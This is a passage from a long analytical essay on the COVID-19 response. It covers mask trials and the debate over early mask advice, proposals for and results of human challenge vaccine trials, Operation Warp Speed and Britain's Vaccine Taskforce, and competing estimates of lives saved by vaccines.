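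In March 2020 the WHO called claims of airborne spread misinformation, which went well beyond the evidence. It could reasonably have said that airborne spread was unproven. Japan's government was already giving better advice that month, telling people to avoid closed spaces, crowded places and close contact, which helps whether the virus spreads by droplets or aerosols. Nobody knows how many infections the delay in acknowledging airborne spread caused, partly because many measures against droplets also gave some protection against aerosols.

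### What the mask trials measured

In laboratory tests, a well-fitted mask catches many of the particles that carry the virus. The effect of a government advising or ordering millions of people to wear masks is harder to establish. Some people ignore the advice, others wear the mask under the nose, and many infections happen at home, where hardly anyone wears one. A trial that offers masks to one group measures the effect of the offer, which may be much smaller than the effect of wearing a mask all the time.

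A trial among pilgrims to Mecca before the pandemic, reported in *Facemask against viral respiratory infections among Hajj pilgrims*, illustrates the difference. Researchers assigned 7,687 people, by tent, to be offered masks or not. Of those offered masks, 25 percent wore them daily, but so did 14 percent of those offered none. If daily use halved a person's risk and occasional use did nothing, the group offered masks would have only about 6 percent fewer infections than the other, a gap that even a large trial could easily miss.

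The first big mask trial of the pandemic was DANMASK-19, which took place in Denmark in April and May 2020, when few Danes wore masks. Bundgaard, Bundgaard and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of Adding a Mask Recommendation to Other Public Health Measures*, randomly assigned about 6,000 adults who spent more than three hours a day outside the home. They gave half of them 50 surgical masks each and advised them to wear the masks around other people. After a month, 42 people in the mask group (1.8 percent) and 53 in the control group (2.1 percent) had been infected. The result was compatible with anything from a 46 percent reduction in risk to a 23 percent increase, so a very large benefit to the wearer is unlikely, but a moderate benefit or none is possible. The researchers did not test source control, the main reason for the April reversal, because they did not follow the people participants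 might have infected.

Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of community masking on COVID-19*, came closer to testing the policy by assigning masks to whole villages. Their trial covered 342,183 adults in 600 villages in rural Bangladesh. Half the villages received free masks, encouragement from local leaders and visits from promoters who stopped people without masks. Proper mask-wearing was 13 percent in the control villages and 42 percent in the mask villages. The main outcome, the share of people who reported COVID-19 symptoms and then had antibodies in their blood, was 0.76 percent in the control villages and 0.68 percent in the mask villages. After statistical adjustment, this was a relative fall of about 9 percent, with a margin of error from almost zero to 18 percent. Surgical masks reduced the share by 11 percent overall and by 35 percent among people over 60. Cloth masks,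 the kind the CDC and the WHO had recommended, reduced it by an estimated 6 percent, but the trial could not rule out no effect.

Only 29 in 100 people changed their behaviour, so universal masking might do more. If the benefit grew in proportion, it would be about a third, though nobody has tested that. The trial also did not support the WHO's fear that masks would create a false sense of security, since people in the mask villages kept their distance from others slightly more often than people elsewhere did.

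Critics have since weakened confidence in the main result. In *A note on sampling biases in the Bangladesh mask trial* (2021), Maria Chikina and colleagues re-analysed the data and pointed out that staff knew which villages would get masks and enrolled noticeably more people in them. *Statistical reproducibility of meta-analysis research claims for medical mask use* (2023) notes that the two groups had 1,106 and 1,086 confirmed cases, a difference of just 20. Most of the 9 percent fall therefore comes from dividing a similar number of cases by a larger number of people, which is misleading if the extra people were less likely than everyone else to fall ill or to report symptoms. Abaluck and colleagues had noticed a surplus of 18- to 30-year-olds, perhaps because families passed off teenagers as adults to get more masks, and found that the result held without that age group. The trial is still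 the best evidence that promoting surgical masks reduces infections, but an effect this small could come from uneven enrolment.

In January 2023 Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, published an updated review of physical measures against respiratory viruses. *Association between face mask use and risk of SARS-CoV-2 infection* quotes the review's conclusion that wearing masks in the community "probably makes little or no difference" to confirmed infections with flu or SARS-CoV-2. The reviewers said their confidence was limited, and their estimate ranged from 28 percent fewer infections to 42 percent more. Tom Jefferson, the lead author, nevertheless told an interviewer that there was no evidence masks made any difference, and many commentators said that masks don't work. In March Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called that reading inaccurate and misleading,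 because the review had examined whether promoting masks slows the spread of viruses and the results were inconclusive. Soares-Weiser's reading fits the numbers better, though the review does count against claims that trials have proved a large benefit.

Evidence on mandates is weaker still, because governments did not impose them at random. *Face masks and COVID-19* cites a German estimate that masks cut transmission by 45 percent, but warns that other measures and changes in behaviour may account for some of the reduction. It also notes that Hong Kong had several epidemics although nearly everyone there had worn masks since January 2020. Mandates also do not guarantee compliance. Bangladesh made masks compulsory in late May 2020, and the share of people observed wearing one fell from 51 percent that month to 26 percent in June.

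### The charge of a "noble lie"

Some critics call the first mask advice a "noble lie", Plato's phrase for a falsehood that rulers tell for the public good. They think officials knew that masks worked but denied it to save masks for hospitals. Reason, a libertarian magazine, makes the milder charge that fear of a shortage clearly influenced the CDC's position. Fauci gave the critics some support in June 2020, when he told TheStreet, a financial news site, that officials had discouraged masks out of concern for health workers' supplies.

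The advice against masks would have been a lie only if officials believed that masks worked, and the evidence suggests that officials did not believe this. On 5 February 2020 Fauci told Sylvia Burwell, a former health secretary, in a private email that masks were for infected people and that the typical drugstore mask was not really effective at keeping out the virus. This matches what he told the public a month later. The research on masks was also thin. *Community use of face masks and similar barriers to prevent respiratory illness* (Brainard, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 33 studies, 12 of them randomised trials, and described the evidence for community use as unclear. Adams had also openly mentioned the supply problem in the same tweet.

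Thin evidence doesn't excuse the words "NOT effective", however. Adams treated a lack of proof that masks worked as proof that they didn't, much as the WHO did with airborne spread. The shortage did not require this, because the CDC could have suggested cloth coverings, which hospitals did not need, in February while asking people to leave surgical masks for nurses. It eventually did recommend cloth coverings. The option was already known, since people in Hong Kong were wearing masks and a March article in the medical journal JAMA called for public masking. It was also cheap, so even a modest chance of benefit justified it. The first advice was therefore a failure, though the weak results for cloth masks suggest that it may have directly caused few extra infections.

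Officials later overstated the evidence in the other direction. Knowledge of who spreads the virus changed between February and April, but no new trial had shown that masks stop those people from spreading it. Fauci told a congressional subcommittee in 2024 that he could not recall any randomised trial supporting the policy, according to The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet.

### What the reversals did to trust

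Experiments suggest that drawing attention to changed advice modestly reduces trust in health authorities. In *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021) showed 1,399 Americans summaries of guidance on masks and three other COVID-19 topics. Some summaries stressed that the advice had changed, others that it had stayed the same. People who read about changes rated the trustworthiness of health authorities at 4.80 out of 7, against 5.17 for the rest. The gap disappeared when participants first read a 98-word message explaining that good advice changes as evidence improves. Officials might have lost less trust in April if they had said in February that their view of masks was provisional. However, participants heard the warning from researchers, and might have dismissed it as an excuse if it had come from the officials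 themselves.

The effect is hard to isolate outside experiments. For *Trust In US Federal, State, And Local Public Health Agencies During COVID-19*, SteelFisher, Findling and colleagues (2023) surveyed 4,208 American adults in February 2022. Among those with less than a great deal of trust in the CDC's information on COVID-19, 73 percent cited too many conflicting recommendations as a major reason, and 74 percent blamed political influence. The question covered all the CDC's advice, which had also changed on testing and on the length of isolation. *COVID-19 and Masking Disparities* classed only 7 percent of the comments it studied on the CDC's Facebook page as furious about the mask contradiction. One commenter had started wearing a mask because the government said it was unnecessary.

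CIDRAP reported that the share of Americans with high confidence in the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, fell by 25 percentage points between February 2020 and June 2022. In a 2026 poll, half of American adults were sceptical of the CDC's recommendations, but the poll also followed more than a year of disputes over health policy in Donald Trump's second term.

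## Proposals to infect volunteers to speed up vaccine trials

The Danish mask trial recorded too few infections to give a clear answer. Vaccine trials face the same difficulty, because participants who are never exposed to the virus provide almost no evidence of whether a vaccine works. In a phase 3 field trial, researchers therefore have to wait until enough of their tens of thousands of volunteers happen to fall ill. In a human challenge trial, researchers vaccinate some volunteers, give the others a placebo, and then deliberately expose all of them to the virus. Doctors had long used such trials for flu and malaria.

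Suppose 50 volunteers get a vaccine and 50 get a placebo, and the researchers then expose all of them to a dose of virus that infects half of unprotected people. About 25 people in the placebo group will catch it. If only 3 in the vaccine group do, the efficacy is 1 − 3/25, or 88 percent, and the researchers know this within weeks. With so few people, the true figure could be from about 63 to 96 percent. This result is enough to show that the vaccine works, but a trial this small would probably miss a side effect that harms one person in a thousand.

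### The proposal and the campaign for it

On 31 March 2020, a bioethicist and two epidemiologists proposed replacing the phase 3 trial of a COVID-19 vaccine with two smaller studies, in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, 2020). Researchers would first infect a few unvaccinated people at rising doses, to find a dose that infected most of them without making them sicker than natural infection does. This would take several weeks and could start before any vaccine was ready. Researchers would then test the vaccine by exposing about 100 healthy people aged 20 to 45 to the virus and isolating them until they were no longer infectious. If the vaccine worked, at least 3,000 people, including elderly and sick ones, would receive it in an ordinary study of side effects lasting several months. Eyal and colleagues thought this route might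 still be several months shorter than the usual one.

Proponents wanted to expose volunteers to the virus in small groups, one after another. Some experimental vaccines against SARS and MERS had made animals sicker when they were later exposed to the virus. If a COVID-19 vaccine had the same fault, a challenge trial would reveal it after harming a few people, whereas a field trial might have vaccinated thousands by then.

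Josh Morrison, who had earlier campaigned for living kidney donors, according to TribLive, co-founded 1Day Sooner in April 2020 to represent people willing to be infected in vaccine trials. Scientific American's *Hundreds of People Volunteer to Be Infected with Coronavirus* reported that the group had nearly 1,500 potential volunteers before anyone had planned a trial. By October, more than 38,000 people from 166 countries had signed up, some only as supporters, according to Science Times' *Thousands of People Worldwide Sign up for COVID-19 Human Challenge Trials* (2020). The group estimated that making one more good vaccine available a day earlier could save up to 1,250 lives.

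### The WHO's criteria and the objections

In May 2020 a WHO working group set out eight conditions for a challenge study, which Jamrozik, Littler and colleagues later published in a journal as *Key criteria for the ethical acceptability of COVID-19 human challenge studies*. The study needs a strong scientific case, and its expected benefits must outweigh its risks. Researchers should consult the public and coordinate with funders and regulators. They should work only at suitable sites, choose participants at the lowest risk, submit the plan to a specialised independent committee and obtain rigorous consent. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *How ethically challenging are challenge trials* observed that the WHO neither endorsed nor rejected challenge trials.

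Much of the disagreement was about treatment. Doctors can stop typhoid with antibiotics if a volunteer in a challenge trial becomes too ill, but they had no comparable treatment for COVID-19. *Viewpoint of a WHO Advisory Group* (Levine, Abdullah and colleagues, 2020) gave this as one reason a challenge trial would be daunting to set up. Fox 5 DC's *Volunteers infected with COVID-19 in human challenge study* reported that Anna Durbin, a member of that group who had run challenge trials of dengue and Zika, thought the risks were too high. Jamrozik and colleagues replied that ethics committees already approve challenge trials of dengue and other viruses that have no specific treatment.

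The estimated risk of death for infected people aged 18 to 30 was about 0.03 percent, and their estimated risk of needing a hospital was about 1 percent. If 100 such volunteers all caught the virus, there would be about a 3 percent chance that at least one died. The real chance would be lower, because the estimate included young people with existing illnesses and many volunteers in a vaccine trial would escape infection.

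Donating a kidney carries a similar risk. Of the roughly 80,000 Americans who did so between 1994 and 2009, about 0.03 percent died within three months of the operation. Eyal and colleagues compared challenge volunteers with organ donors and with volunteer firefighters, whom society admires for taking such risks. But a kidney donor knows who will benefit and can be fairly sure that the transplant will help. Evans (2020), in *Human Infection Challenge Studies*, argued that a challenge trial needs a realistic expectation of getting vaccines to people sooner, not just a possibility. Surgeons also understand a donor's risks well, while nobody in 2020 knew how a mild case might affect a young person years later. The comparison shows that the danger alone was a poor reason to forbid a trial that had a fair chance of saving time.

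Eyal and colleagues also argued that many volunteers would catch the virus anyway, so taking part added little risk. This argument is less convincing, because a volunteer who stayed at home might have avoided the virus until a vaccine arrived, and would have been more likely to do so the sooner the trial produced a vaccine.

Levine and colleagues also objected on scientific grounds that a vaccine that protects healthy young adults may not protect the elderly, who were in most danger. Supporters proposed comparing antibody levels in older people with those in protected volunteers, but this required knowing which level was protective, and nobody yet did. Supporters also pointed out that vaccinating the young could protect the old by reducing spread. Even so, a challenge trial would have given weaker grounds for vaccinating the old first than a field trial that included them.

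A volunteer's death might also have damaged trust in vaccines generally. *Ethics review of COVID-19 human challenge studies* (Williams, Craig and colleagues, 2022) reports that British researchers found broad public support for the trials in surveys and focus groups, but adds that 1Day Sooner's publicity may have influenced the answers. People who approve of a trial in a survey might still react badly if someone died in it.

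### What the British studies found

Britain was the first country to go ahead with a challenge trial. More than 100 scientists and others, including 15 Nobel laureates, called for such trials in an open letter of 14 October 2020, and the British government provided more than $45 million for the first one, according to *Leishmaniac Quest for Developing a Novel Vaccine Platform*. A special ethics committee examined the plans in stages from November 2020 and approved the infections in February 2021.

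Between 6 March and 8 July, 36 healthy people aged 18 to 30 entered the study, which Imperial College London led at the Royal Free Hospital in London. Researchers put a very small dose of the virus into each volunteer's nose. Six of the first volunteers were due to take remdesivir, an antiviral drug, as a precaution. Two of the 36 already had antibodies, which left 34 for the main analysis. Ben Killingley and colleagues reported in 2022 that 18 of these (53 percent) became infected and that nobody fell seriously ill.

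Christopher Chiu, who led the research, later described the symptoms as generally mild in a talk summarised in *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies* (Kalimuddin, Waickman and colleagues, 2026). Nearly all the infected volunteers lost their sense of smell, but it had returned or greatly improved within six months. A follow-up, *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study*, found that infected volunteers scored slightly lower on cognitive tests than the others for up to a year. The groups were tiny, but the result gives some support to earlier worries about lasting effects.

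Because the researchers knew exactly when each volunteer was exposed to the virus, they could follow an infection from its first hours. They measured how well rapid antigen tests tracked infectious virus, and Chiu says this influenced British advice on how often people should test. They also discovered infections so brief that the volunteers had no symptoms and made no antibodies, as *Human challenge models for vaccine development* describes. Immune cells had reached the lining of these volunteers' noses very early. Ordinary studies would almost always miss such infections.

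The London researchers did not test a vaccine. When their last volunteer went home in July 2021, Britain had been vaccinating people for seven months.

A team at Oxford tried to infect people who had already had COVID-19, since researchers would need to do this to test new vaccines on a largely immune public. In *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection*, Jackson, Marshall and colleagues (2024) gave 36 volunteers the same virus as the London team, starting with the same dose and raising it 10,000-fold. Five volunteers had brief infections, but none developed a sustained infection or had a serious adverse event. Yet 14 of the 36 later caught the Omicron variant outside the trial. Because immunity that blocked the original virus had not stopped Omicron, researchers would need a newer strain to test new vaccines.

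### How much time a challenge trial could have saved

Pfizer announced its phase 3 result on 9 November 2020, 15 weeks after the trial began. To beat that date, researchers needed a challenge strain, a stock of virus pure and well characterised enough to give to people, and had to find the right dose of it.

The dates below assume that a determined effort would take 13 weeks to make the strain, 6 weeks to find the dose, and 5 weeks to expose vaccinated volunteers in batches, watch them and analyse the results. They also assume that these volunteers get their first injection on 27 July, as the first phase 3 participants did, and need 5 weeks for two injections and a full immune response.

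| Order for the strain | Strain ready | Dose found | Vaccine result | Compared with Pfizer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2020 | 1 July | 12 August | 5 October | 5 weeks earlier |
| 25 May 2020 | 24 August | 5 October | 9 November | Same day |
| 15 June 2020 | 14 September | 26 October | 30 November | 3 weeks later |

The first row starts the day after Eyal and colleagues published their proposal. The last row starts on the day Anthony Fauci said the National Institutes of Health would begin making a challenge virus, according to a 1Day Sooner release that eGlobal Travel Media carried. On these assumptions, the American effort began three weeks too late to save any time. The British team exposed its first volunteers almost 17 weeks after Pfizer's announcement.

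Even the first row may be optimistic. Imperial expected its strain of the Delta variant to be ready in January 2022, about eight months after the WHO classed Delta as a variant of concern. If the first strain had also taken eight months, one ordered on 1 April would have been ready in December. Isolation rooms were another limit. The London study took about 18 weeks to admit 36 people, and at that pace 100 would have taken nearly a year. A vaccine trial could have admitted people faster than this cautious search for the right dose, but only with many more rooms. Belgium set aside $22 million for such facilities in June 2020.

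Having the strain earlier would not have helped much by itself, because the volunteers could not have been ready for exposure before 31 August. To save more than five weeks, companies would have had to vaccinate them before phase 3 began. With first injections on 1 June, a result could have come on 10 August, 13 weeks before Pfizer's. But someone would have had to order the strain by 24 February, five weeks before the proposal appeared, and on 1 June Pfizer had not yet chosen which candidate vaccine to take forward.

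The FDA would also have had to be willing to act on an early result. It wanted at least half the participants in a vaccine trial to have had two months of follow-up after their last injection, and Pfizer reached that point only in the third week of November. If the FDA had kept to this rule, a challenge result in October would not have brought the vaccine forward. A challenge trial would therefore probably have saved between zero and five weeks, far less than the several months supporters had hoped for.

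Governments could not have known in the spring of 2020 that phase 3 would end quickly. It did so partly because the virus was spreading fast in the countries that hosted the trials. *Progress and Pitfalls in the Quest for Effective SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) Vaccines* records a worry from 2020 that governments would suppress the virus so well that field trials would drag on. A challenge trial would have been a valuable safeguard against that, and a way to compare vaccines directly. Making a challenge strain would have cost very little compared with a month of the pandemic, and would not have committed anyone to using it. Given what people knew at the time, governments should have ordered one in April 2020, even though the delay in making it probably did little harm. Their decision to rely on phase 3 for the first vaccines is much easier to defend, since those trials also tested safety and included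 older people.

### Challenge trials in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now struggle to find people they can infect. Imperial College London has finished recruiting for a study of the Omicron subvariant BA.5 and is seeking up to 38 vaccinated adults for another, of EG.5.1. Only about 20 percent of those who come forward will have antibody levels low enough to continue, according to Imperial's *COVHIC003 Participant Information Sheet* (2026). EG.5.1 spread widely in 2023, so the challenge strain is about three years behind the virus in circulation. The study is part of MUSICC, an international project to develop vaccines that stop people from catching and passing on coronaviruses.

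More countries are learning to run challenge studies. Singapore has begun one with the Delta variant in a purpose-built isolation unit. A lack of suitable quarantine facilities had hampered earlier attempts there. *A Canadian first* (Chin, September 2026) reported that researchers in Montreal and Halifax were infecting volunteers with flu, partly to build expertise for a future pandemic. To prepare for the next emergency, the WHO has also issued new guidance, *Key criteria for the ethical acceptability of controlled human infection studies*, which sets seven conditions, according to CIDRAP's *Standard Operating Procedures*.

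Regulators remain cautious. Officials from the European and Australian medicines agencies joined a panel on dengue vaccines at the June 2025 symposium in Singapore that Kalimuddin and colleagues describe. The panel agreed that challenge trials could help companies drop weak candidates early but could not yet replace large field trials. It was open to companies including challenge results alongside field data in an application.

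## Vaccines in eleven months, Operation Warp Speed and the search for treatments

Companies developed the first COVID-19 vaccines without challenge trials and faster than anyone had developed a vaccine before. Developing a vaccine often takes ten years or more. Moderna and the National Institutes of Health settled the design of their vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after the virus's genome became public. Testing the vaccine and learning to make it in bulk took nearly all of the next eleven months.

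### The research behind a two-day design

SARS-CoV-2 enters human cells using its spike protein, which almost all the leading vaccines train the immune system to recognise. The spike changes shape as it fuses with a cell, and antibodies work best if they recognise the earlier shape. Researchers learned this from respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of lung infections in babies. A vaccine against that virus failed in 1966, and it took until 2013 for scientists to identify the early shape of its fusion protein and see that it was a better target. By 2016 they had worked out the equivalent shape for a human coronavirus. They then found two small changes that would hold the protein in that shape, and both Moderna and Pfizer's partner BioNTech used this method.

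The two companies also relied on messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries a cell's instructions for building a protein. An mRNA vaccine contains instructions for the spike, which the body's cells then build for a short time. The manufacturer needs only the virus's genetic sequence, so nobody has to grow the virus. But laboratory-made mRNA used to cause severe inflammation, and it broke down before it could enter a cell. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania largely solved the inflammation problem between 2005 and 2008 by altering one of the molecule's building blocks. Pieter Cullis and colleagues in Canada did much of the work on the tiny fat droplets that protect the mRNA.

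Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, traced how much of this the US government had paid for. They found $337 million of directly relevant spending between 1985 and 2019, or about 1 percent of what it spent on mRNA vaccines once the pandemic was included. Part of the money went to Moderna in 2016 for an mRNA vaccine against Zika. The count leaves out other governments, foundations and companies, so the real investment was larger. Okuyama (2022), in *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, compared BioNTech and Moderna with a Japanese company that failed to produce an mRNA vaccine quickly, and concluded that years of research and trials on other diseases had made the difference. (American funding for this research has since come under closer scrutiny, as Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues (2026), in *National Institutes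 of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research*, observe.)

The vaccines came quickly partly because of luck. No regulator had approved an mRNA product before the pandemic, and the method would not have been ready if the virus had appeared in 2010. Scientists had also studied coronaviruses since SARS and knew which protein to target. Knowing a virus's genetic sequence is not always enough to make a vaccine, since scientists have had the sequence of HIV since the 1980s and still have no vaccine against it.

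### Overlapping trials and fast results

Vaccine companies normally run tests one after another, partly because the later stages are very expensive and most candidates fail. In 2020 they ran some animal studies alongside the first human trials, combined trial phases, and used data from other vaccines made with the same technology. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that every company still gathered early safety and antibody data from a small group before starting its large trial. The companies mainly cut waiting time, at the risk of wasting money on a candidate that failed. Moderna went from its first volunteer to its phase 3 trial in 19 weeks.

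The results of the two mRNA trials come from *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine* (Polack, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) and the FDA's *Moderna COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020).

| | Pfizer-BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 43,548 | About 30,400 |
| Interval between doses | 21 days | 28 days |
| COVID-19 cases, vaccine group | 8 | 11 |
| COVID-19 cases, placebo group | 162 | 185 |
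| Efficacy | 95 percent | 94.1 percent |
| Margin of error | 90.3 to 97.6 percent | 89.3 to 96.8 percent |
| Severe cases, vaccine against placebo | 1 against 9 | 0 against 30 |

The groups were almost equal in size, so the efficacy can be calculated from the case counts alone, as 1 − 8/162, or 95 percent. Pfizer counted illness that began at least a week after the second dose, and Moderna at least two weeks after it, but Pfizer's count of severe cases includes any that began after the first dose.

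A bad autumn wave in the United States sped up the trials. Moderna had 95 cases by 7 November and another 101 two weeks later. So few of the infections were in the vaccine groups that chance could not plausibly explain the difference from the placebo groups. The evidence was weaker for older people. Moderna estimated 86.4 percent efficacy in those aged 65 and over, with a plausible range of 61 to 96 percent.

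Side effects were common but mostly short-lived. About 92 percent of people who got Moderna's vaccine had a sore arm and 69 percent felt tired, while serious medical events were equally frequent in the vaccine and placebo groups, at 1 percent. The companies followed the typical participant for only about two months after the second dose, so they could not know how long protection would last. They counted people who fell ill, so they also did not know how well the vaccines prevented transmission. Protection against infection later faded, especially against Omicron, while protection against severe illness lasted better.

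### How Operation Warp Speed worked

The US health and defence departments ran Operation Warp Speed together. Moncef Slaoui, who had led vaccine research at the drug company GSK, was its chief adviser, and Gustave Perna, an army general and logistics specialist, was its chief operating officer. The government announced the programme in May 2020 with a goal of 300 million doses, the first to be ready by January 2021.

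Slaoui's team first chose vaccine candidates, requiring each to have promising data from animals or early human trials, a realistic chance of starting phase 3 between July and November 2020, and a manufacturing process that could reliably yield more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. The team spread its choices over three technologies so that an unexpected flaw in one could not make the whole programme fail. Besides mRNA, it backed viral vectors, which are harmless viruses that carry the spike gene into cells, and protein vaccines, which contain the spike itself. Only the protein method had a long record in licensed vaccines.

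| Company | Technology | What the US government paid for in 2020 | Outcome in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | mRNA | Doses only | FDA authorization in December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | Development, manufacturing and doses | FDA authorization in December 2020 |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Viral vector | Development, manufacturing and doses | FDA authorization in February 2021 |
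| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | Development, manufacturing and doses | No authorization |
| Novavax | Protein | Development, manufacturing and doses | FDA authorization in July 2022 |
| Sanofi-GSK | Protein | Development, manufacturing and doses | No authorization |

The next step was at-risk manufacturing, which means making a product in quantity before anyone knows whether it works. A company spending its own money would normally wait for the phase 3 results before building up production. The government took over much of that risk by paying for factories and doses in advance. The first doses of a successful vaccine would then already be in storage when the results came in, though taxpayers would lose the money spent on any vaccine that failed.

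Officials then dealt with shortages. Some manufacturers were waiting 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week. The Defense Production Act lets the government move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue, and by December 2020 the government had used it for 18 supply contracts. Army engineers oversaw the expansion of factories. The State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians, and programme officials asked the military to lend 16 people to check quality at two plants.

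The two successful mRNA vaccines were funded very differently. Moderna was a small company with no product on the market, and had received $2.5 billion in federal money by December 2020, according to Medical Xpress (2020). Pfizer paid for its own trials. In July 2020 it agreed to sell the US government 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, payable only if the FDA authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. Pfizer's partner, BioNTech, had separate support from the German government.

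The first vaccine to succeed came from Pfizer, which took no American development money, and it might have arrived at about the same time without Operation Warp Speed. But Pfizer had a guaranteed buyer, and it used technology that came partly from publicly funded research, as CIDRAP's *35 years of US investment in research led to development of mRNA COVID vaccines* points out. The programme probably made more difference to Moderna, which could hardly have paid for a 30,000-person trial and a huge increase in production by itself. Without Moderna, Americans would have had far fewer doses in the first months of 2021.

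The government had committed about $13 billion to vaccines by the end of 2020. By March 2022, it had spent $31.9 billion on the two mRNA vaccines alone. Lalani and colleagues found that 92 percent of this went to buying doses, including a billion doses to donate abroad.

Operation Warp Speed missed its production goal. By 31 January 2021 companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what Pfizer and Moderna had promised by the end of March. Vaccination was also slow. *Analysing the Launch of COVID-19 Vaccine National Rollouts* reports that by mid-January 31 million doses had arrived but health workers had given only 12 million. The federal government had left this step largely to the states, and Congress did not approve substantial money for it until late December. Planning the injections should have been much easier than developing a vaccine, and officials had known for months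 that they would need to do it.

### Britain's Vaccine Taskforce

Patrick Vallance, the British government's chief scientific adviser, had seen by the end of March 2020 that vaccines and treatments needed a dedicated team, according to a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. The Vaccine Taskforce began work in April. Its first chair was Kate Bingham, a biotechnology venture capitalist, and its staff came from industry, universities and the civil service. A panel of four ministers made the main spending decisions.

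Britain started from a weaker position than the United States. Alexandra Jones, a senior official, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that it had strong research but little vaccine manufacturing, and no capacity to make mRNA vaccines. It could not order domestic factories to produce what it needed, so it had to be an attractive customer. The taskforce negotiated each deal separately, paid for trials of the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine, and spent over £405 million on manufacturing. One plant in Oxford made the active ingredient for more than 76 million doses.

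The UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023) explains how the Taskforce chose from about 200 candidates. Its specialists ruled out any that could not enter human trials in 2020, examined the rest in detail, and chose vaccines that used several different technologies. By mid-November the Taskforce had agreed terms for seven vaccines and 367 million doses, more than five for every person in the country. The Treasury had approved £5.2 billion for this in July, or nearly £80 per person.

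Ordering so much looks extravagant until one considers the odds. The taskforce gave any single candidate a 5 to 10 percent chance of proving safe and effective. If the seven had been independent of one another, the chance that at least one would work was

1 − 0.95⁷ = 30 percent, or 1 − 0.90⁷ = 52 percent.

By its own estimates, the taskforce might easily have ended up with nothing. At least six of the seven vaccines won British approval, though two came too late to matter much. The estimates used odds for a vaccine still at the animal-testing stage, which were too low for candidates that already had human data by the autumn. The candidates were also not fully independent, since nearly all of them used the spike protein and would have failed together if it had been a poor target. Buying a broad portfolio was the right decision on the evidence of 2020, and would have been right even if most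 of the vaccines had failed. The number of successes reflects how easy a target the virus turned out to be at least as much as it reflects the quality of that decision.

### The case for spending far more

Those odds also suggest that seven vaccines were too few. At 10 percent each, a 90 percent chance of at least one success requires 22 independent candidates, and at 5 percent it requires 45. Governments could have funded that many together, without any one country paying for them all.

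Michael Kremer, a Nobel laureate in economics, had argued since the spring of 2020 that governments should invest much more. In early 2021, Juan Camilo Castillo, Amrita Ahuja, Kremer and other economists estimated in *Science* that the capacity to vaccinate 3 billion people a year was worth $17.4 trillion to the world in lives and economic output, or $5,800 per person vaccinated. Governments were paying $6 to $40 per course. They also estimated that capacity for another billion people a year would still be worth $576 to $989 per course, even if it took months to build.

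Companies would not build enough capacity by themselves because a company earns perhaps $40 from a vaccine course that is worth thousands of dollars to society, mostly to people other than the buyer. A factory can therefore lose money even when its benefits to society are many times its cost. An ordinary order for doses doesn't fix this. If a government orders 100 million doses, the company earns the same revenue whether it builds a small plant and delivers them over two years or builds a large one and delivers them in six months, and the small plant costs less. Castillo and colleagues therefore wanted governments to pay for capacity directly and to reward speed.

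One objection is that money could not buy equipment and trained workers that did not exist. GAO's account of 12-week waits for supplies supports this, and extra spending in late 2020 might mostly have raised prices. The economists' answer was to invest in the supplies as well, and to start early. Their estimates also assumed that vaccination would end the crisis, which new variants made less true than it had seemed. Even if the benefit of the extra billion courses was only a tenth of their lower figure, though, it still exceeded the highest price governments were paying.

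The Independent Panel's estimate of $10 trillion in lost output by the end of 2021 comes to about $14 billion a day over two years. The United States, the largest funder, committed less to vaccines in all of 2020 than the world lost on an average day. Money was available, since Congress had already passed an emergency package of over $2 trillion in March 2020. Operation Warp Speed and the Vaccine Taskforce did far better than most of the pandemic response, but governments did not use an option that was known, affordable and very probably worth its cost.

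### How many lives the vaccines saved

Published estimates of how many deaths COVID-19 vaccines prevented differ roughly eightfold. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in 185 countries between 8 December 2020 and 8 December 2021, or 14.4 million using only officially reported COVID-19 deaths. Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025), in *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved*, estimated 2.5 million, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million, over a period almost four times as long.

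Watson and colleagues modelled how the virus spread in each country and fitted the model to the number of deaths. They then ran it again without vaccines and took the difference. In the run without vaccines, they assumed that people would have mixed exactly as they did in reality. But many countries reopened in 2021 because people were vaccinated. For rich countries, the model gives 8.0 million extra deaths in that year alone, while the actual toll since the start of the pandemic was about 2.5 million. Governments would surely have imposed new restrictions long before deaths got that high, and many people would have stayed home without being ordered to. Fewer people would have died than the model estimates, but there would have been another year of lockdowns. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to predict such reactions.

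Ioannidis and colleagues criticised earlier work for relying on strong assumptions without allowing for uncertainty. They took a simpler approach, estimating how many vaccinated people of each age caught the virus, how many of them would otherwise have died, and how far the vaccine reduced that risk. This avoids modelling an entire epidemic without vaccines, but the estimate of deaths prevented depends heavily on how deadly the virus was. Ioannidis has published some of the lowest estimates of its fatality rate, and a lower rate means fewer deaths prevented.

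British figures suggest that 2.5 million is too low. Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* cites a study that credits vaccines with saving almost 450,000 lives in England and over 25,000 in Scotland by March 2023. If the 2.5 million estimate were also right, two countries with less than 1 percent of the world's people would account for nearly a fifth of all the lives saved. Their populations are relatively old and were vaccinated early, but that can hardly explain so large a share. The true global figure probably lies somewhere between the two main estimates.

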